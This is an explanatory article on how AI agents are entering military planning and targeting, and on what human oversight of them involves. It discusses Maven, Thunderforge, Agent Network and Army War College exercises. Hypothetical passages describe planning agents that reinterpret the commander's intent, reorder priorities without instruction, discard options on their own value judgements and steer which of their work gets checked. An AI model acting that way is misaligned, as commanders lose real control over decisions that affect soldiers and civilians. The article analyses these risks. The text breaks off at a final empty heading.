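# Human oversight of AI agents in military planning and analysis

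## Military planning, AI agents and where the human stands

Military planning turns a commander's aim into orders that units can carry out. Staff officers have traditionally done this work themselves, but armed forces are now handing parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. Officers supervise the agents and approve what they produce. This supervision is usually called human oversight.

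The plans cell in a U.S. Army division, a formation of more than ten thousand soldiers, has nine posts, including planners for manoeuvre, intelligence, artillery and supply. Harrell estimates in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), an Army paper on large-scale combat, that a fully staffed cell needs about two days to take a plan through every step. In a headquarters that uses AI agents, one officer would instead read options that the agents produced in seconds. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, promises roughly this of Agent Network, a system it launched in June 2026. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department adds that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

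Trials have measured how much faster AI tools are than human planners, though on problems much smaller than a division's plan. In DASH-2, a U.S. Air Force experiment, planners received a list of targets and a fixed stock of aircraft and weapons, and had to plan attacks in detail. Human staff wrote three options in about 16 minutes. AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of those would not have worked, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as the human teams, and two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer would need more than 100 hours to read one company's solutions at a minute each.

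In the next trial, DASH-3, people took around 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The AI systems took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted that result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The trials are good evidence that the AI systems are fast, but they are weak evidence that a machine could plan a campaign, because the options were tactical and only the best system scored 97 per cent.

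### How a staff makes a plan

No commander can read every intelligence report, count the fuel and check the law in person, so a staff of specialists does it. Some US divisions have posts for more than 580 people. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, trace the American arrangement to a Napoleonic model some 200 years old and argue that it is now too slow. (The Pentagon's AI office supported their study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, an AI company, so theirs is partly a case for the product.)

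Planning starts when a headquarters receives a mission from the level above. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes the steps that follow. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the task demands and what it knows about the enemy, the ground and its own forces. It then develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for reaching the objective. The staff analyses these plans, normally by war-gaming (playing out move and countermove), then compares them and presents them to the commander. The commander approves one, and the staff writes it up as an operations order.

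The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists five tests that a course of action has to pass before it reaches the commander. The plan must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in what it would sacrifice, suitable to the task and its purpose, complete, and distinguishable from the other candidates. The last test is easy to overlook, but without it a commander could receive ten options that differ only in their start time and so amount to a single choice.

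The commander's intent, a short personal statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, applies to all of this. It exists because plans fail, and subordinates who know the purpose can depart from the plan when something unforeseen happens and still serve the higher commander's aims, as the Marine Corps Association explains in *Commander's Intent*.

Planning continues after the first order. Harrell describes three groups working at once. One controls the current fight, one prepares the next, and the plans cell looks beyond that. Harrell uses the example of the U.S. 9th Infantry Division in Normandy, which in June 1944 passed through another division's lines, crossed a river, reached the far coast of the Cotentin peninsula and turned ninety degrees to attack Cherbourg. Under today's organisation, one cell would have run the passage of lines while a second finished the orders for the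 crossing and a third planned the attacks to the west. The plans cell works out the operation day by day, and the cell that takes it over refines it into blocks of two or four hours. Harrell wants the handover done face to face, because a new team asks questions and notices problems that the first team no longer sees after days with the same plan.

Real staffs often fall short of this. Harrell reports that in the Army's large exercises, staffs tend to go straight from drafting a course of action to targeting, without the analysis in between. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process // Organizing and Conducting Planning*, also describes negative trends in exercises and stresses that staffs need time and training to master the process. Anyone comparing agents with human planners should consider how staffs actually work as well as how the manuals describe them.

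### How targets are nominated and approved

Targeting is the part of planning in which a force selects and ranks what it may attack or otherwise affect, and matches a means to each. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible, such as a computer account. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the work into six phases:

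1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and guidance.
2. Staffs develop targets and put them in order of priority.
3. Planners analyse which capabilities could produce the effect the commander wants.
4. The commander decides, and the headquarters assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed the next round.

The land, air and sea components of a joint force develop targets and nominate them for a joint list. The intelligence directorate sets priorities for analysis and validation. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may fight. Civil affairs officers advise on protecting civilians. The joint force commander approves the final list or delegates that authority.

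A no-strike list contains objects that an authority has designated as protected. Germany attached a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, to make clear that objects can be listed for policy as well as legal reasons, and that attacking a listed object is therefore not always unlawful. Commanders must also notify national authorities of other targets that are sensitive because a strike could harm many civilians or have political consequences.

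The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes the two main kinds of targeting by how much time staffs have. Deliberate targeting applies when they have time to put a target into a plan, and dynamic targeting applies when they identify it too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours. Either kind of target can be fixed, like a building, or moving, like a convoy. The doctrine treats targeting as a function of command that requires the commander's own involvement and draws on strategists, operators, intelligence analysts and lawyers. The commander and these specialists have much less time in dynamic targeting.

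### Command and control

Armed forces group planning and targeting under command and control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines command as setting the intent and the initial conditions, and control as changing those conditions as the situation develops. A general commands by ordering a division to cut off a peninsula and deciding which brigade leads. If the lead brigade then finds its bridge destroyed, headquarters exercises control by sending a fragmentary order (a short amendment to an earlier order) to cross elsewhere. In the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), planning continues through execution and the staff revises the plan by fragmentary order, so control lasts as long as the operation does.

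Richard and colleagues point out that this account does not specify who, or what, performs each function. A commander could therefore keep all of command while software took over much of control, without anyone formally deciding that it should.

### From decision support to teams of agents

How much work passes to the software depends on the type of system. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. A prominent American example is Palantir Technologies' Maven Smart System, which gives commanders a digital map display. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters for a region or theatre, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A basic system of this type takes over collecting, sorting and displaying information, while the officer still decides what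 to ask and where to look.

An AI agent takes over that choice as well. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025) distinguishes ordinary software, which follows rules its designers fixed in advance, from agents, which interpret new situations and adapt to them. Richard and colleagues describe an agent as an AI model together with the software around it: a memory, a set of tools and a loop that calls the model repeatedly. Suppose an officer wants to know whether a brigade can cross a river by Thursday. A basic decision-support system displays the bridges. An agent looks up the bridges, finds that one load limit is missing, searches the engineers' reports for it, checks the weather forecast and gives an answer. In doing so, it makes several small decisions about what is relevant without the officer's involvement.

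In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. Richard and colleagues sketch how this could work in planning. Commanders give the system a campaign objective. One subagent models supply, another strike options and a third intelligence collection, and the orchestrator merges their work into complete courses of action. The machine therefore divides the work and reconciles the parts, which the plans chief and the working group do in a human staff. Their proposed system would also reorder its priorities when the enemy moves or the weather changes, without waiting for instructions, so it would have a share of control under the definitions above.

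Liikola and Blomvall expect such systems to find solutions that no single agent would reach, and to offer commanders alternatives outside their institution's habits. Their article is conceptual, and the scenario from Richard and colleagues is an illustration. Both sources help identify which tasks would move from people to machines, but they are not evidence of how well machines would do them.

### In, on and out of the loop

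Discussions of military AI usually describe the human's place with three labels. A person is in the loop if the system waits for their approval before proceeding, and on the loop if the system proceeds unless they stop it. People are out of the loop if the system acts without giving anyone the chance to approve or stop it. The labels come mostly from debates about weapons, but they also fit planning software. For example, an orchestrator may have to wait for a signature before it sends out an order, or it may send the order after ten minutes if no one objects.

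The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only a person's position in the sequence of events. Two majors might each have to approve the same plan to cross a river by its northern bridge. One spent yesterday on the analysis and knows that the staff rejected the southern bridge only because nobody could confirm its load limit. The other opened the file four minutes ago and has a map, a summary and a button. Both are in the loop, but if an engineer now reports that the southern bridge will carry tanks, only the first major will see at once that the choice is open again. The second has no reason to connect the report with the plan. A third officer who was on the loop but had done yesterday's analysis would understand the operation better than the second major does.

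Richard and colleagues make the general point that an operator's presence does not by itself ensure oversight. A real decision requires understanding, evidence, time and the freedom to refuse, as well as approval.

### Four functions that can pass to a machine

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers a finer description. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that people and machines share into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The paper also warned that automation changes the human activity that remains, as well as replacing some of it.

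In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning later questioned whether ranking systems by their level of automation predicts how people will perform with them, and whether the rankings help designers of highly automated systems at all. This is a serious objection to using the levels to predict performance. It is a weaker objection to the division into four functions, which is still a convenient way to record who does what.

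In the planning system that Richard and colleagues sketch, agents acquire information by choosing which sources to query, and analyse it by turning the results into estimates of supply, strikes and intelligence needs. The commander selects a course of action, and units carry it out on human orders. A spokesperson could truthfully say that a human makes every decision in this system, even though the first two of these four functions, acquiring and analysing information, are almost completely automated.

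The functions are less separate than that statement implies. An orchestrator that presents three courses of action has already done part of the selecting by discarding others. Richard and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent's choice of sources carries decision rights because it determines what information the commander has. If no agent queries the engineers' reports, the southern bridge does not appear among the options, even though the commander is free to choose among those that do.

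## How a team of AI agents produces a plan

When agents plan, several decisions move into the software, including the choice of sources. Knowing the software's parts helps identify the others. Richard and colleagues assembled a generic design from the technical and policy literature on agents, but they do not claim that any deployed command system takes this form.

### The parts and how they work together

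An officer uses the operator interface to state a goal, receive recommendations, watch the system and override it. Behind the interface, the orchestrator divides the task and decides when to call the AI model. The model interprets, reasons and picks the next action. It is usually a large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Memory contains notes from the present session, whatever the system has kept from earlier sessions and shifts, and the document collections it can search. Tools are the functions the system can call, such as a map database, a drone feed, a weather service or another command system.

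These parts run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool performs it, the result goes into memory, and the model reads the memory before choosing again. A subagent runs its own loop and returns its result to the orchestrator, often as a few paragraphs of prose. Richard and colleagues describe such systems by seven properties.

| Property | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The system keeps information between sessions and shifts, so the one an officer uses in March may behave differently from the one that testers examined in January. |
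| Objective flexibility | It changes its priorities when the situation changes, without an instruction, and its new goals may depart from the assigned one. |
| Expanding integration | The set of databases, tools and subagents it can reach may grow after the authorities have certified it. |
| Open-ended action space | It composes new actions as it reasons, so designers cannot list them all beforehand, and a broad goal leaves the limits of its authority unclear. |
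| Proactive information seeking | It decides for itself which sources to query. |
| Accumulated non-determinism | Small random differences at one step carry over into the next, so the same request can end in quite different results. |
| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | Agents hand work to one another in loosely structured text, and one agent's output becomes another's input. |

In this account, agency is a matter of degree, so a product can have only some of these properties. Richard and colleagues inferred the consequences of these properties without running experiments.

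### A campaign plan, step by step

Richard and colleagues sketch a planning system with subagents for supply, strike options and intelligence collection. Their scenario has no geography, so suppose that a corps (a formation of several divisions) faces the river with the two bridges, and a port lies sixty kilometres beyond it. The commander's objective is to take the port within ten days and keep it usable.

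The orchestrator first interprets that sentence. "Usable" could mean only that ships can dock, or that the cranes and the fuel depot must survive as well. In a human staff, the plans chief settles this during mission analysis, asking the commander if necessary. An agent may also ask if its designers built it to, but it may instead adopt the looser reading and continue.

Next, the orchestrator divides the work among three subagents. A human plans chief would divide it among people who hold standing posts, so the civil affairs officer can raise refugees on the roads even if the chief forgot about them. But if the orchestrator creates no subagent for refugees and none of the three checks for them, the plan will omit them.

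The supply subagent estimates how much fuel and ammunition the divisions will need and how much can cross the river. The data for these estimates is hard to get. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study of ammunition resupply and air tasking, found that much of the necessary data exists only at individual units, often in slides or unit-specific spreadsheets, and that getting access to it was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. A logistics planner who lacks a figure can call the unit, and may know from experience which units' figures tend to be too high. The subagent either leaves the gap or fills it with an assumption, and that choice determines how much uncertainty the plan carries.

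Meanwhile, the strike subagent looks for ways to keep enemy reinforcements away from the crossing, such as hitting a rail junction or a fuel depot. Any target among these options would still need nomination and approval, but the subagent has chosen which effects to model, a choice the officer who plans artillery and air strikes used to make. If it models only destruction, nobody will compare the strikes with a deception or with jamming the enemy's radios.

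The collection subagent proposes where to send drones and which signals to intercept. On a human staff, a collection manager ranks such requests. The draft plan already favours the northern bridge, so the subagent sends the drones there, and the southern bridge's load limit stays unconfirmed. Most of the evidence over the next few days concerns the northern bridge, which comes to look like the better-supported choice mainly because the system examined it more closely. Richard and colleagues describe the same circularity at sea, where a system that chooses which sensors to query also judges whether its picture has gaps.

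The orchestrator then merges the three results into complete courses of action. Each result may be sound on its own but assume a different timetable from the others. Richard and colleagues point out that conversations between staff officers used to help catch such mismatches, and that the orchestrator replaces those conversations. Merging also involves value judgements. Suppose the fastest plan would lead to more deaths at the bridge, while the safest would reach the port on day twelve, two days late. An orchestrator that drops the safest plan for missing the deadline has decided what the commander would accept. A human staff might drop it too, but a staff officer could first ask the commander whether the two days matter.

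The commander now reads three options and chooses the northern crossing. So far people have made two decisions in this example, the objective and the final choice.

On the fourth day, an enemy battalion moves towards the port and forecasters expect heavy rain. A human staff would first have to agree that the change was serious enough to reopen the plan. The system updates the plan without being asked, and may put speed ahead of keeping the port usable. In a related scenario, Richard and colleagues observe that a sensible response to new intelligence and a misreading of the commander's intent can produce identical output. An officer who sees only the revised plan cannot tell which of the two caused the change.

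Options from earlier sessions also influence the revision through the system's memory. On the first day, the system set the southern bridge aside because the records did not give its load limit. If the memory contains only the conclusion that the bridge is unsuitable, every later version of the plan will rule it out, even though its load limit is merely unknown. A human planner who had rejected the bridge could at least explain why. Similarly, in the naval scenario, the system passes its observations and inferences to the next watch without marking which are which.

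Another headquarters that gave the same system the same objective would probably receive different options, and at a different time, even if neither staff made a mistake. An officer who makes the request once sees only one of the plans the system could have produced and does not know how much those plans vary.

Commanders have always left decisions like these to other people, and most never hear about the call to the supply unit. An agent's logs might preserve more detail than a human staff does. But staff officers usually know when they have made a decision. They can tell the commander that it was close, and a colleague at the next desk may overhear and object. A system of agents has similar safeguards only if its designers build them.

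### Maven, the system in daily use

The Maven Smart System is mainly a decision-support system, to which Palantir has added language models and agents. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that software could search drone video for objects of interest. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on live video with a yellow box. An operator selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or weapons so the operator can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator then picks an aircraft or weapon, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

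Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this sequence publicly in March 2026. A former senior defence official dismissed the video as an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not show everything the system does, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In the video, Stanley used "courses of action" to mean choices of an aircraft or weapon for one target, whereas the corps at the river needs a ten-day plan. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, does list deliberate planning among Maven's capabilities.

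In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known figure for Maven's effect, but it compares an exercise with a war. It also measures only the labour saved, so it doesn't show how carefully the 20 people checked each target.

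Use has grown quickly, and US forces relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. In May the AI chief told Congress that the system had more than 50,000 users (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubled every six months, and the gap is a reason for some caution about the company's growth figures. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Marines now also file their situation reports through a Maven application. The same system therefore carries both the reports that units send up and the picture that commanders see, so officers have fewer independent sources to check that picture against.

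Stanley's office counts this consolidation as a success. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. Sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) were more reserved, cautioning that the Pentagon had disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments. A large number of accounts is compatible with both views, since it does not show how much any headquarters has changed the way it plans.

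Allies are buying Palantir's software too. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. In December 2026, Poland signed a $300 million contract to bring Palantir into every branch of its armed forces (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

### What the language model does in Maven

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to Maven's data. CSIS describes three tools built on it. Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have their own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets non-programmers build functions that call a language model. Until spring 2026, the underlying model was Claude, from the AI company Anthropic.

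Accounts of Claude's importance differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on, because Maven's functions for combining data and assessing damage are older than language models. The article says Claude helps synchronise the other parts and simplifies the operator's work, but does not itself recommend targets. Scientific American likewise reported that Claude summarises information and has no connection to weapons. But Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, described a larger role for language models in an interview that CSIS cites. He said they can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

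These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a model that never recommends a target still influences which target is chosen if an analyst reads its summary of 3,000 detections instead of the detections themselves.

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard the model is to remove. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their military products. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would use Maven without Claude (*US Marine Corps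 will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Prior (2026) reported in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* that a federal judge permanently blocked the designation in August.

Replacing the model matters more to the officers who supervise such a system than an ordinary software update does. The screen may look the same, but anyone who had learned where the old model's summaries tended to go wrong would have to learn this again for the new model.

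### Prototypes that plan

Thunderforge comes closest to the system in the river example. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. The design combines Scale AI's agents with language models from Microsoft and with Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril (DefenseScoop, 2025). It is intended to help Indo-Pacific Command and European Command develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments (Defense One, 2025). These tasks are far broader than those of the tools in the Air Force's DASH trials, which matched aircraft to targets.

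The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quoted, describes agents that simulate war games and refine proposed courses of action. In a human staff, the intelligence officer normally plays the enemy and tries to make the plan fail. If one set of agents both writes the plan and plays the enemy, the same error about the southern bridge could appear on both sides, and the game would not expose it. Designers could reduce this risk by giving the opposing agents different sources or a different model.

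*Media Monitor* (2026), a short summary of an item in Breaking Defense, describes Thunderforge as deployed at both commands in October 2026. It adds that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups, and that agents build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that took specialists weeks. The item promoted an e-book by Scale AI and did not name the organisation that ran the test. The 36 per cent figure is best read as a vendor's claim until someone publishes the method, though it is more modest than the speeds in the DASH trials and more plausible for a whole staff.

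The U.S. Army's COA-GPT is experimental. The Army Research Laboratory took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, where it generated and compared courses of action, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Amar Marathe, who manages the project, considers communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific difficulty when people and systems work in several places. COA-GPT therefore lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as write. The corps commander could outline the quays, the cranes and the fuel depot so that the system need not infer what "usable" covers. But the drawing would not show how many lives or days the commander would give up to save the cranes. The laboratory plans to study how generative AI changes the duties of planning staffs and which skills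 planners will need.

Other American units are testing narrower uses. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado, trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets. The commander then decides whether to fire. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a task force under Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire team of agents for defending networks, including network analysts, but this may not mean that the whole team is in use yet.

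An earlier British project, Machine Speed Command and Control, which ran from 2021 to 2024, gave the agents much less to decide. It put human planners in the lead and agents in support, and required the agents to explain their output without overwhelming the planners. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of one prototype, the Stakeholder Mapper. Two former planners worked through the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943 by talking to each other, as planners do in mission analysis. When they wanted to know how various parties would react to an event, they asked the agent. In another version, a second agent followed their conversation and suggested an event to examine, which they could accept, refine or reject. After 10 to 15 minutes, the prototype returned a diagram of the interested parties, a description of each one's view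 and the source passages it was based on.

The planners continued their own analysis while they waited, so they had something to compare the answer with. Their counterpart in the river example would receive finished options without having done that work. The trial is evidence that such an arrangement is possible, but it provides little evidence of how well it performs. Both planners belonged to the research team, team members imitated some of the second agent's functions by hand, and the language model is now several generations old. Turner and colleagues also argue that campaign plans have no correct answer, so a tool should aim to be useful to planners rather than accurate. This is reasonable for a map of political interests, but the load limit of a bridge has a correct answer, and a campaign plan depends on many such facts.

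### Agent Network and the agents outside it

The Pentagon's AI office leads Agent Network with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The project builds on Palantir's work underlying Maven and on agent-orchestration software from Lumbra, a smaller company. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Department of War says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight during development and fielding.

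The AI office, CDAO, describes the project on its website as agent "development and experimentation" for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The word "experimentation" suggests that the June launch began a programme rather than delivered a finished system to three headquarters.

The promise about targets still allows a good deal of selection earlier in the process. A system that scans continuously has to select which developments to bring to a commander's attention. In a human headquarters, the officer on watch makes that choice, for instance when deciding whether to wake the general. If the agents classify a movement of trucks as routine, the commander receives no option to approve or refuse.

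A Pentagon official who works on intelligence security, outside the Agent Network programme, raised a different concern in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Many defence offices are starting to deploy agents. The official welcomed the chance for people to build their own, but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought it nearly impossible to govern them all.

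This is one anonymous opinion, but the numbers support it. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had deployed more than 60,000 agents by May 2026. An agent that a staff officer builds in an afternoon can affect a plan, even though it may have none of the programme office, contractors or promised testing that Agent Network will have. Stanley listed real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict among the uses, but the testimony does not mention who checks the answers.

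## What the human does when agents do the analysis

Supervising a team of agents takes more than approving or rejecting a finished plan. Before the agents produce anything to approve, the supervisor has to state the intent, frame the problem, set limits and delegate authority. The supervisor also has to choose what to inspect, decide, stop the system if necessary, and answer for the result. A commander can share these tasks with a staff, but someone has to do each of them.

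### The supervisor's tasks

In the river example, the commander states the intent by explaining what a "usable" port includes and what they would give up for it. For instance, the cranes must survive, and arriving two days late is acceptable if it saves lives at the bridge. A commander who doesn't explain this and later approves the plan has accepted the orchestrator's interpretation of "usable", probably without noticing that another was possible.

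Framing the problem means working out what stands between the force and its purpose. In an operation to seize a port, the staff may see the main problem as crossing a river, keeping enemy reinforcements away, or feeding the city once the fighting stops. Each framing requires different subagents and different facts. An officer who only approves plans receives the framing along with the plan, and may compare three ways to cross the river without considering whether the crossing is the main problem.

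The supervisor also decides what the agents may do without asking. The corps might let them query any database and redirect drones within a fixed area, but let only a person change the objective, the timetable or the proposed targets. Liikola and Blomvall expect multi-agent systems to support tactical adjustments during combat, given sufficient authorisation. Someone has to write that authorisation, say when it expires and decide who can withdraw it, or officers will learn how far the system's authority extends only by seeing what it has already done.

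The supervisor doesn't have time to check everything the agents produce, so they have to choose what to check. The southern bridge's load limit is missing and could change the whole direction of the attack, so it is worth opening the engineers' records to find out why. The fuel arithmetic can probably go unchecked. An approver reads only what is in the summary, which in effect lets the orchestrator choose which parts of its own work are inspected.

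Deciding can mean choosing an option that nobody has put on the screen. The commander can combine two courses of action, ask for a fourth, or wait a day for a better report on the bridge, but an "approve" button offers none of these options.

Stopping a planning system is harder than refusing a plan. A refusal blocks the next order, but drones are still flying where the collection subagent sent them, and units are still acting on yesterday's plan. To stop the system, the supervisor needs to recognise that something has gone wrong, recall what is already under way and have people who can continue the work by hand. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, propose that planning staffs stop and work without the machine as soon as it begins to erode their understanding of the plan or the mission.

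The officer who briefs the plan also has to answer for it to superiors, to the soldiers who carry it out and perhaps to an inquiry. A signature establishes who is responsible but does not help that person explain why the corps crossed in the north.

### When the machine goes first

Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in which people gave up part of the work of framing the problem, or did it badly. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame focused on U.S. Army Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of results from earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

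Donovan's first recommendation ignored resource limits, but it looked sound and the team built its plan on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised the plan was flawed. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. If the players had first listed their own resources, they could have checked the recommendation against that list.

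In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they clearly did not just adopt it. But the scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's output all failed to mention Taiwan, an omission the lead facilitator noticed.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is by design unable to reason about situations without precedent. One exercise cannot support so broad a claim, and they call the evidence anecdotal themselves. The students missed Taiwan too, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, several generations ago. The exercise more convincingly supports the narrower lesson that if the people framing a problem leave something out, they cannot rely on the software to add it. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem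 before they put it to a model, which takes little effort and would have helped in the July wargame even if the model had been better.

### How the job changes without an order

Commanders can hand the framing of problems to software, usually without announcing it. Three questions help to detect this: who has the right to decide what, who talks to whom, and who knows what. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two American researchers on command and control, used these questions to compare ways of organising a headquarters. Regulations mostly cover decision rights. Who talks to whom and who knows what depend on habits and equipment, so a new system can change them without any change to the regulations.

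An air battle manager, who directs aircraft during a fight, has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, and instead prepares the information and packages the options for a general who does. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the U.S. Air Force's recent trials, says in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, "We want the computers to do that work." Formal authority would not change, because the general would still decide. But software would take over from the battle manager in determining which options reach the general, which is also a decision right, even if no regulation lists it.

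The 18th Airborne Corps' 20 or so Maven users matched a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people in 2003. The corps commander's formal authority may not have changed. Many of the 2,000 presumably collected, copied and relayed information, and software can take over that work without loss of judgement. Others probably knew that one unit's reports always ran late or that a particular source had been wrong before. That knowledge is lost when they leave the process unless someone has recorded it. The staffing figures don't show how much of the reduction came from removing people who relayed information and how much from removing people who exercised judgement.

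Written rules are only starting to catch up with the use of agents. In September 2026, Tucker reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Agents are already in use, so by the time the permissions arrive, some headquarters will have settled by habit who decides what.

### Three designs for a smaller staff

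A headquarters could also redesign its staff deliberately. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study for CSIS, describes three ways to do so. Each leaves people with a different part of the supervisor's job.

| Design | Who decides what | Who talks to whom | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Small staff sections review their agents' conclusions before the commander decides. | Each section works with its own agent, and the agents pass results to one another. | Specialists understand their own part in depth. |
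| Relational | One person, probably the commander, chooses among complete plans from competing clusters of agents. | Agents negotiate within a cluster, and people connect the clusters. | The commander sees whole plans but little of the work behind them. |
| Adaptive | A small staff steers a planning agent, and the commander steers the staff. | Staff and agents exchange drafts and corrections continuously. | The staff knows what it asked for and how the answers changed. |

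In the networked design, an intelligence agent sends its estimate of where the enemy will go straight to the agent that plans artillery, while officers check each agent's work. This means experts do the checking, but it could slow the flow of data. In the relational design, the human's main job is to frame the problem. A commander might ask one cluster of agents to plan a defence and another to plan a pre-emptive strike, then compare the two plans. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that a commander without enough experience, education and judgement will struggle to ask the right questions. In the adaptive design, the staff might ask for a defence along a ridge and a river and add lessons from past battles. Other agents then adjust the plan for supplies and the enemy's likely routes.

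Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the adaptive staff, but the evidence for it is weak. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of strikes and a landing, giving 90 scores per design, but no headquarters tried the designs. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers then discussed what the models had written. The adaptive staff came first overall with an average of 4.39. The study describes it as the highest scorer in all three scenarios, but the relational staff beat it in the landing by 4.60 to 4.23. The overall average is also hard to explain, because the adaptive staff averaged 4.07 for the blockade, 4.40 for the strikes and 4.23 for the landing, which would produce 4.39 only if the strikes received nearly all the weight.

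The study's tests of statistical significance add little, because 90 scores from three models are not 90 independent judgements. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge funding from the Pentagon's AI office, and the team assembled its source texts with Donovan, a product of Strohmeyer's employer. They call the results "only illustrative", which is fair. The designs are still useful as descriptions of what people might do. They also raise a useful concern about their own case. If, as the military saying goes, plans are worthless but planning is priceless, using agents puts at risk what a staff learns by working through a plan.

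### What the Air Force trials measured

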